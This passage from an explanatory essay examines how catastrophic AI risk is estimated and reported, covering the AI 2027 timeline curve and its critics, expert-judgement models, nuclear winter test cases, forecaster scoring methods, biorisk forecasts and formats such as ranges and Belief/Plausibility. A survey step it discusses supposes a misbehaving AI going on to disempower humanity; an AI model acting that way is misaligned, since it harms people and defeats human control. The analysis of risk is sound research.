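On the second curve, an error of a factor of 65,000 in the measured horizon moves the date by less than two years. The 10 percent speedup per doubling, which was set by judgement, matters far more. If each doubling were only 5 percent faster than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months instead of 50. This curve has a latest possible date built into it, much as the Ditlevsens' equation for the AMOC had a tipping point built in.

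The curve was one of the main targets of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025). The critique also objected that the model lacked a sound conceptual basis and did not fit past data well enough. Someone who can manage any project that takes a year may need few new skills for one that takes ten, so an infinite horizon is not absurd in itself. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not justify the specific figure of 10 percent.

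Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, released a revised version in June 2025. titotal thought it met some of the objections but that most still stood. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal demanded too close a match to past data in several places. The modellers defended theirs as the least bad model available, and said that publishing it let other people see and attack their reasoning. One blogger had already done so, opening the code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero (*The practical value of flawed models*).

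Progress could still be fast even if the support for a curve is weak. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project updated its dates again in November 2026, after a new METR report, and how many other people were reconsidering theirs. But early dates would not confirm the equation, because a steep curve of another shape could also produce them.

The AI Futures Project also uses modelling to estimate what a policy would change. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next AI model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model to study a different policy,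 in which companies wait before using each new AI model for AI research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. This wait recurs with every new AI model, which probably explains why 14 days can achieve more than a single delay of six weeks.

Nobody can check the figure of 2 to 3 days, even afterwards, because nobody will see the world in which Anthropic started training on time. The length of the delay is known, but its effect depends on how well research continues without the new AI model, which the modellers have to estimate. The difference between the dates with and without the delay may still be more reliable than either date. If the forecast puts dangerous capabilities a year too early in both cases, the error cancels, but a mistake about how much research relies on the newest AI model would not.

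### Judgement in another form?

| Model | Measured inputs | Judged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | None | All six probabilities |
| Bates | None; the survey records opinions | All six probabilities and the way to average them |
| Murray and colleagues | Test scores, some incident data | What each score means for attackers, much of the baseline |
| Anterola and colleagues | Results of the simulated attack, survey and spending data behind the loss total | Shares of the loss, effect of AI, effect of restricting access |
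| *AI 2027* | Time horizons of past systems | Shape of the curve, horizon needed |

One way to test whether a model is only judgement in another form is to keep the data and change who makes the judgements. When Murray and colleagues replaced human experts with simulated ones, the estimated effect of AI on losses could change more than tenfold. Carlsmith alone, using one body of evidence, produced a range of 1 to 40 percent. By this test, the models' totals are mostly judgement, so they deserve little more trust than a careful person's direct estimate, and possibly less where a long chain of steps has lowered the number.

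Defenders have a better case when they reply that a model shows where people disagree and which input matters most. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts agreed fairly closely with the whole group on most steps. The main exception was whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, to which the whole group gave 57 percent and the experts 76. Bates thought that this step explained almost all of the gap between the two totals, 18.7 percent for the whole group and 29.6 for the experts. On a log scale, it explains about three fifths. Readers can work that out only because Bates published the estimates for each step as well as the totals.

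The uncertainty in a model does not always come mainly from one step. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores" when one risk involves many interacting scenarios.

An explicit model can also help people set a rule that does not depend on the model's total. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies add safeguards once an AI system completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. They argue that this rule would remain valid even if the $67.9 billion total were revised.

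## What can be tested when the quantity itself cannot?

Researchers can test some steps of a nuclear winter calculation separately, and occasionally a disaster lets them test several at once. They can also test the people who supply judgements by asking them questions whose answers can be checked. Some models and forecasters have failed such tests badly. The implications of a failure for the untestable number depend on how closely the test resembled the real case.

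### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991, during the Gulf War, the Iraqi army set fire to about 600 oil wells and other installations in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen, three of the scientists behind the theory of nuclear winter, used the theory to predict the effects of the smoke. Sagan said on television that they would be very similar to the effects of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a "year without a summer" (Discover, 1992). He said starvation seemed likely in South Asia, and perhaps in a significant part of the Northern Hemisphere.

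The fires would produce less than 1 percent of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war. But Turco calculated that sunlight would heat the smoke and might lift a significant amount of it to just below the stratosphere, where it would spread widely. If the smoke cooled the Tibetan plateau by even a couple of degrees, it might shut off the summer monsoon. Turco later complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out".

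The monsoon did not fail during the Kuwait oil fires of 1991. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) describes flights through the smoke that May and June. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, less than halfway to the stratosphere. The fires gave off about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions had assumed. The smoke particles also attracted water, so rain probably removed them within days.

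Other forecasters had come closer. Richard Small, at a Californian think tank, expected most of the smoke to rise only about 3 kilometres, and most of it did. British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that Michael MacCracken, who led a group at Lawrence Livermore, thought the worst plausible fires would produce pollution like a bad day at Los Angeles airport. The most alarming forecast was badly wrong, but the fires did not show that climate models were useless.

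They did expose a doubtful input to the theory. The latest nuclear winter calculations assumed that burning petroleum turns about 6 percent of its mass into soot, and that petroleum supplies about 34 percent of the soot from a war. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8 percent over two burning pools of oil, which they considered more like the oil fires of a war. Using the pool values would reduce the total soot in the war calculation by 18 to 25 percent. The input is worth correcting, but most of the assumed soot came from other fuels.

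The fires provide much less evidence about whether smoke from a burning city would reach the stratosphere, because the wells burned separately and their heat was too weak to push smoke through the stable layers of air over the Gulf. A firestorm is far more intense. Still, if the monsoon had failed, supporters of the theory would surely have counted that as a success for it. Critics may therefore count the wrong forecast against the forecasters' confidence and their assumptions about soot and rain, but not against the whole theory.

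### Smoke that did reach the stratosphere

In 2017, thunderstorms that formed over wildfires in western Canada carried smoke to a height of 12 kilometres. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smoke then rose to 23 kilometres within two months because sunlight heated its soot. Satellites could detect the plume for more than eight months. Nuclear winter researchers had predicted in the 1980s that sunlight would make sooty smoke rise this way, but according to Toon, quoted in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), nobody had observed it before.

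Observations of the plume confirmed one step in the chain and corrected another. Soot made up only about 2 percent of the smoke but was enough to lift the rest. However, the smoke's lifetime was 40 percent shorter than a standard model calculated, because the model left out chemical reactions that sunlight sets off in organic particles. Toon accepted that the cooling in a nuclear winter might therefore be somewhat shorter than models had predicted. The size of that correction is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much of the smoke from a burning city would be organic matter and how much would be soot.

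Robock and colleagues cite the wildfire plumes as support for the theory, and the plumes do support the claim that sooty smoke rises by itself once it is high enough. Kuwait's smoke also warmed in the sun, by about 25 °C a day near noon, but it started low and climbed little. Together the two cases suggest that the starting height matters a lot, and the teams that simulated an India–Pakistan war disagreed about that height. Neither case shows how high a city fire would lift its smoke, so citing only one of them favors one answer without evidence that it applies to cities.

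### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for testing experts before relying on them. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps 10 or 20 "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low value, a 5 percent chance of being above the high value, and an even chance of being above or below the middle value. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

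Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from that pattern as the expert being scored. The table applies the standard formula to two imaginary experts.

| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
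| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines how much each expert's answers count in a combined distribution. Even if the overconfident expert's second score were three times the careful expert's, the careful expert would have over 2,000 times the weight. In practice, organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is as low as the overconfident expert's.

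The method suits physical quantities best. For a study of nuclear winter, the seed questions could be about the amount of fuel in already surveyed districts, or the height of smoke from past fires. Seed questions for P(doom) are much harder to write. Questions about next year's AI test scores have answers, but the method helps only if people who answer them well are also better at judging the chance of a catastrophe in 2080.

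### The tournament forecasters' record

The 2022 tournament allows a partial check of that assumption, because its participants forecast both short-term events and catastrophes by 2100. Outcomes are known for 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests, and to gold-level performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was reached in July 2025.

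| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Each of the four results alone gives a Bayes factor of 2 to 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying these factors would give about 65 if the results were independent, but all four reflect the same general advance, so the right factor is much smaller, perhaps not far above 2 to 4. Even a large factor would be evidence only about the speed of AI progress, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe.

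The superforecasters had made the same error before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of forecasts from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

On other subjects, the tournament's participants expected too much change. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule does well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would keep doing well until a catastrophe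 happened, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters.

The participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the most accurate people would therefore do little to settle the dispute between the worried and the sceptical. Short-term and long-term forecasting may depend on different skills, or 38 questions may be too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

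### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

Organisers usually pay forecasters for accuracy after the event, but they could not do so after human extinction. Since they can pay only if humanity survives, a forecaster earns the most by giving extinction a probability of zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods that instead reward people by comparing their answers with one another.

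In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. This is meant to reward careful research, because what such research shows is usually the best guess about what other careful people will say. The danger is that forecasters could also match each other without doing the research. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They might all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead to the same answer,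 the other two have to do it as well to win.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar quantities a few weeks ahead. One group expected rewards for matching the real outcomes, a second expected rewards for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. When the comparison covered the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they had reason to trust, rather than people like themselves. The experiment therefore didn't test how two equal teams would behave on a question that nobody can answer.

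The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how everyone else will answer. Part of the reward depends on how accurate that guess is. The rest depends on whether the person's own answer is more common than people guessed:

score for an answer = ln(actual share who gave it / average guessed share)

Suppose 100 researchers say whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 percent. On average they guess that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Each yes earns ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each no earns ln(60/75), or −0.22. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high will expect more agreement than the group as a whole expects, so the honest answer should also seem the more profitable one. (Prelec's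 formula uses a geometric average of the guesses.)

Most of the experiments on the serum didn't really test the formula, because the researchers just told people that honest answers would earn the most. According to Lehmann, telling people this does make them more honest. In one experiment, people giving away real money gave 44 percent of their earnings. People answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77 percent, or 47 percent if they were told that honesty paid. There is much less evidence that the formula itself works, and Lehmann does not yet recommend using any of these methods for science or policy.

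People can also agree on a false answer. In an experiment with a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and were less honest than people who received a fixed fee. Even when nobody cheats, these methods reward people for honestly reporting a wrong assumption that their whole field shares. Reciprocal scoring could also have hidden the main finding of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, because a sceptic who believed 0.1 percent but had to match a team of worried experts would have earned the most by answering about 20 percent.

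We may also learn little about the subject itself from how well people predict their colleagues' answers. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers could have experiences of their own, participants also predicted the answers of people with similar expertise. Only four of about 50 correlations between the accuracy of these predictions and participants' other answers were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

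### Forecasts with a checkable trigger

Forecasters can also say how they would change their estimate if a particular event happened soon. If the event happens, anyone can check whether they changed the estimate as they said they would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

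Taken at face value, the experts' figures then implied a risk of 1.5 percent. That is consistent with a total risk of 0.3 percent only if the condition was unlikely to be met in time. A chance above 20 percent would by itself push the total above 0.3 percent. But an expert who learns that AI passed the test years early can also conclude that the test was easier than it seemed, and so a weaker sign of danger. A trigger works better if forecasters say in advance how they would treat an early result.

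In a second study, after o3 had met the condition, the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, which shows that the 1.5 percent estimate had not become the general view. This was a different panel, so the result does not show that anyone broke a commitment.

These 77 people also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. The research organisation Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025 (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

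| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI. But the result counts strongly against the 27 percent the median forecaster expected. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

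Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a trial that had not happened. If a repeat of the original trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent. Such a result is closer to the danger than the virology test because it measures what novices can do in the lab, not what a model can answer in writing. The models in the original trial are more than a year old, so a repeat would be valuable.

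Neither study tests the risk estimates themselves, and if no such outbreak occurred in 2028, that would be only slight evidence for 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent. A conditional forecast shows whether people change their minds consistently, but not whether their estimates are right.

### Outside the tested range

A failed test is more useful for correcting a model than for correcting a person's forecast. When Hobbs and Radke found less soot than the calculations assumed, anyone could rerun them with the new value and see how the result changed. When AI achieved a mathematical result that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, we learned that they had underestimated AI, but not which of their beliefs about extinction to correct. A reader can only give their forecasts less weight, and the tournament results suggest that weighting forecasters by accuracy would hardly change the estimate.

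Tests of models also carry over to new cases more reliably when the same physical process is involved. Sunlight heats soot from a forest and soot from a city in the same way, so the 2017 plume is good evidence about one step in a nuclear winter. No comparable theory explains why someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well should also forecast human extinction well. The ranking of forecasters also depends on the question. Superforecasters did worst on AI test scores and best on the laboratory trial, although Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

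Both kinds of test provide weaker evidence outside the range researchers tested. A soot model that works for a forest may fail for a collapsed concrete city, and a forecaster who is reliable about the next three years may be no better than anyone else about the next 75. When the next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, researchers will learn whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on long-term risk, but those people's estimates for 2100 will still be 70 years from resolving.

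## Should the answer be a probability, a range or no number?

Tests of models and forecasters do not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so anyone who reports on it still has to choose how to express the answer. Other fields have chosen differently. The National Academies gave no figure for the cooling after a nuclear war, the IPCC ties words to ranges of probability, and US intelligence agencies attach levels of confidence to their conclusions. People disagree about whether governments should use probabilities for AI at all.

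### The case for keeping probabilities out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments have to justify costly policies to people who disagree. They do not object to companies relying on forecasts, or to forecasting as an academic exercise. They think there are only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

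One way to estimate a probability is by induction from the record of similar events. Car insurers' estimates might differ by 20 percent depending on the accident data they use, which is good enough for setting prices. Forecasters of AI risk have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

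A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. For example, astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. There is no such theory for technological progress and politics.

That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record gives almost no support to a forecaster's judgement of rare events. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never answers below 1 percent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that if the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred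 million questions before the first was 95 percent likely to have the better score.

That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the same scoring rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. People could therefore detect the exaggeration in a field with many rare events. The stronger objection is that skill in such a field might not carry over to human extinction.

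They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a ban on releasing AI models openly would do so if it were based on someone's guess. They add that officials do not reliably understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, described a P(doom) of 15 percent as optimistic.

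*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that forecasters can't give a probability to an event they can't describe. AI may be able to cause harm in ways nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters can reserve some probability for "anything else", as Carlsmith did, but they have even less basis for that number than for the others.

### What vague words hide

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in defense of numerical estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman pointed out that words such as "negligible" are also claims about probability, and that readers vary widely in how they interpret them.

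Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic would move to one in a thousand, and the worried person only to 10.2 percent, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and the worried person had given it 80 percent. Comparing their numbers shows that they also disagree about events that could happen soon.

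But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it gives one in 100,000, and that alone is ten times the sceptic's total. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more concerned".

The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "unlikely" covers both a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance of reaching Mars by 2050, though a space agency might plan differently for each. He also rejects the complaint that giving a number implies knowledge the forecaster lacks, because people can ask how much evidence supports it. That works in conversation, but readers of a published figure usually cannot ask.

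Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, dislikes P(doom) and would rather ask what policy would be enough to prevent extinction. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one commenter objects that a policy lowers the risk without removing it, and finds it more useful to estimate the chance of a bad outcome *given* a particular strategy. A single P(doom) mixes the danger of the technology with a guess about how hard people will try to control it. If a forecaster gives a low figure because they expect governments to act, that figure doesn't justify government inaction.

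Leaving out numbers also has a drawback. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that studies of catastrophic AI risk typically express uncertainty through narratives and scenarios, which makes them hard to use for setting limits on risk or comparing policies.

Readers of the 2024 essay also objected that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they say restrictions are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, they need evidence for this claim too. They say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than a finding about AI, and people who would be exposed to the risk could also demand a justification.

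### Ranges and one-sided bounds

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that someone who gives an event a chance between 25 and 50 percent is saying that it is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss. They are not saying where in the range the chance lies, so the midpoint, 37.5 percent, is not a fair summary. They would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and would sell one for 50 cents or more, but would do neither at prices in between. Mathematicians call such a range an imprecise probability.

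A range can be too wide to be useful. If someone starts with a range of 0 to 100 percent, evidence can never narrow it, because no Bayes factor moves either end. Evidence can also widen a range. In the earlier example, a Bayes factor of 10 moved the sceptics from 0.1 to 1 percent and the worried group from 25 to 77 percent.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, rather than predicting the risk itself. A planner with such a threshold only needs to know whether the risk is above or below it, so even a wide range is enough if it doesn't include the threshold.

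Suppose, with invented figures, that a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of $3,000 trillion, or $10 million for each of 300 million citizens. It can do nothing or choose one of two policies:

- A safety programme costs $0.1 trillion and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth.
- A long halt to AI development costs $75 trillion and halves the probability.

If the probability is p, the programme is better than doing nothing when

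0.1 × p × 3,000 > 0.1

which means that p is above about 0.03 percent. The halt is better than the programme when p is above about 6 percent.

A government that accepts "at least 0.1 percent" can justify the programme without an upper bound, and one that accepts "at most 3 percent" can rule out the halt without a lower bound. A range of 0.1 to 25 percent is enough to justify the programme, but its upper bound is too high to rule out the halt.

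A bound such as "at least 0.1 percent" needs evidence as much as an estimate does, even though it sounds cautious. The sceptics' median was 0.1 percent, so about half of them gave that figure or less.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two quantities that separate the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it, which neither a probability nor a range does. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

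Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three unseen faces. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces could also have stars. Someone who assumes that the unseen faces resemble the others would give a probability of 1/3.

An expert can report on AI in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), leaving ignorance out. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the probability is again 1/3.

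Two very different reports can then produce the same probability:

| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a catastrophe | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility of a catastrophe | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability by Lohn's rule | 25% | 25% |
| Probability if ignorance is split equally | 25% | 49.9% |

Two experts may both answer "25 percent" when the first claims to know the odds and the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only the number would miss this difference. More research would probably do little to change the first expert's answer but could easily change the second's.

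The last row uses another common rule, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, so the second report no longer translates to 25 percent. Even under Lohn's rule, the figure is sensitive to small changes in C. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise the probability from 25 to 40 percent.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the worried group could in theory have the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The reasons the two groups gave suggest otherwise, and Lohn expects the worried group to have a high C and the sceptics a high N.

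### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the analyst multiplies the experts' numbers. This gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 to agreement on a catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 to conflict between the experts.

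Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so 0.03 becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the experts' values for each number and rescales the results. If neither expert reports any ignorance and both have equal weight, the result is the geometric mean of their odds.

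| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
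| As above, and they share the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The experts gave similar answers, but the combined Belief runs from 3 to 32 percent and the Plausibility from about 4 to 100 percent, depending on the analyst's assumptions. Those assumptions therefore affect the results more than the differences between the experts do.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts conflict strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, combining their estimates with the rule gives it 100 percent.

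Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and the strange results are an important shortcoming. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy. Lohn recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

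Those extra questions are worth asking even if nobody uses the combination rules. But a high Plausibility is easy to misread, because any possibility that people know very little about has one. The second expert above gives a catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7 percent and *no* catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.9 percent. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high values may motivate more aggressive policy, but such a value is a poor reason for it on its own.

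### One claim in every format

The table applies each format to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and to the government's choice between the programme and the halt. The two single probabilities are the averages of 0.1 percent and 25 percent from the earlier discussion of pooling.

| Report | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely, but a serious concern" | Cannot compare it with either threshold |
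| 12.6% (average of the probabilities) | Choose the halt |
| 1.8% (geometric mean of the odds) | Choose the programme |
| Between 0.1% and 25% | Reject doing nothing, but remain undecided about the halt |
| At least 0.1% | The same |
| At most 25% | Remain undecided about everything |
| Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 99.7% | Reject doing nothing, and look for evidence before deciding on the halt |
| No number | Look for a policy that helps whether the risk is large or small |

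The single probabilities give the clearest guidance, but they differ because they depend on the choice of averaging rule, which the government may not know about. The range is less decisive but shows which decision the evidence supports. Belief and Plausibility also give a reason to expect that research could change the answer. They can serve as bounds here because they come from a single report, but they may not once an analyst combines reports from experts who disagree.

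### Choosing without an agreed probability

Defenders of probabilities argue that a government cannot avoid them, because whatever it does implies one. With the figures above, a government that rejects the programme acts as if the risk were below 0.03 percent. But it might also reject the programme because it doubts that the programme would work or values the loss differently, so nobody can infer a probability from its decision alone.

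Some decision methods avoid agreeing on a probability by comparing options across many assumptions. One version calculates each option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option under the same assumption. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. This table adds the cost of each policy to the expected loss from a catastrophe, in trillions of dollars:

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 25% | Largest regret |
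|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 750 | 300 |
| Programme | 2.8 | 675 | 225 |
| Halt | 76.5 | 450 | 74 |

The method favours the halt, though some people may expect it to favour modest policies. It doesn't require agreement on a probability, but the result depends on where the top of the range is set. If the range ended at 10 percent instead of 25, the programme's largest regret would fall to 45 and the method would favour the programme.

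A broader analysis would also vary the effects of each policy, and a halt that made a catastrophe more likely would be the worse choice in both columns. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that it is uncertain even whether AI policies will help or harm. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. This approach has attracted some support. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial agreement on near-term policy between people with opposite views of AI's long-term future.

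The approach works less well when a policy helps in one future and harms in another. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would spread the means of defence if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now. That recommendation is not robust by their own standard. It makes sense only if they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence fairly unlikely, at least in the near future, so they are still judging likelihood without giving a number.

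*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for advanced AI, relies on a similar judgement. It starts from "a real possibility" that AI will transform society within ten years, and argues that governments must begin now because the necessary institutions take years to build. "A real possibility" works as a lower bound on the probability, but a reader cannot tell whether it means 1 percent or 30 percent.

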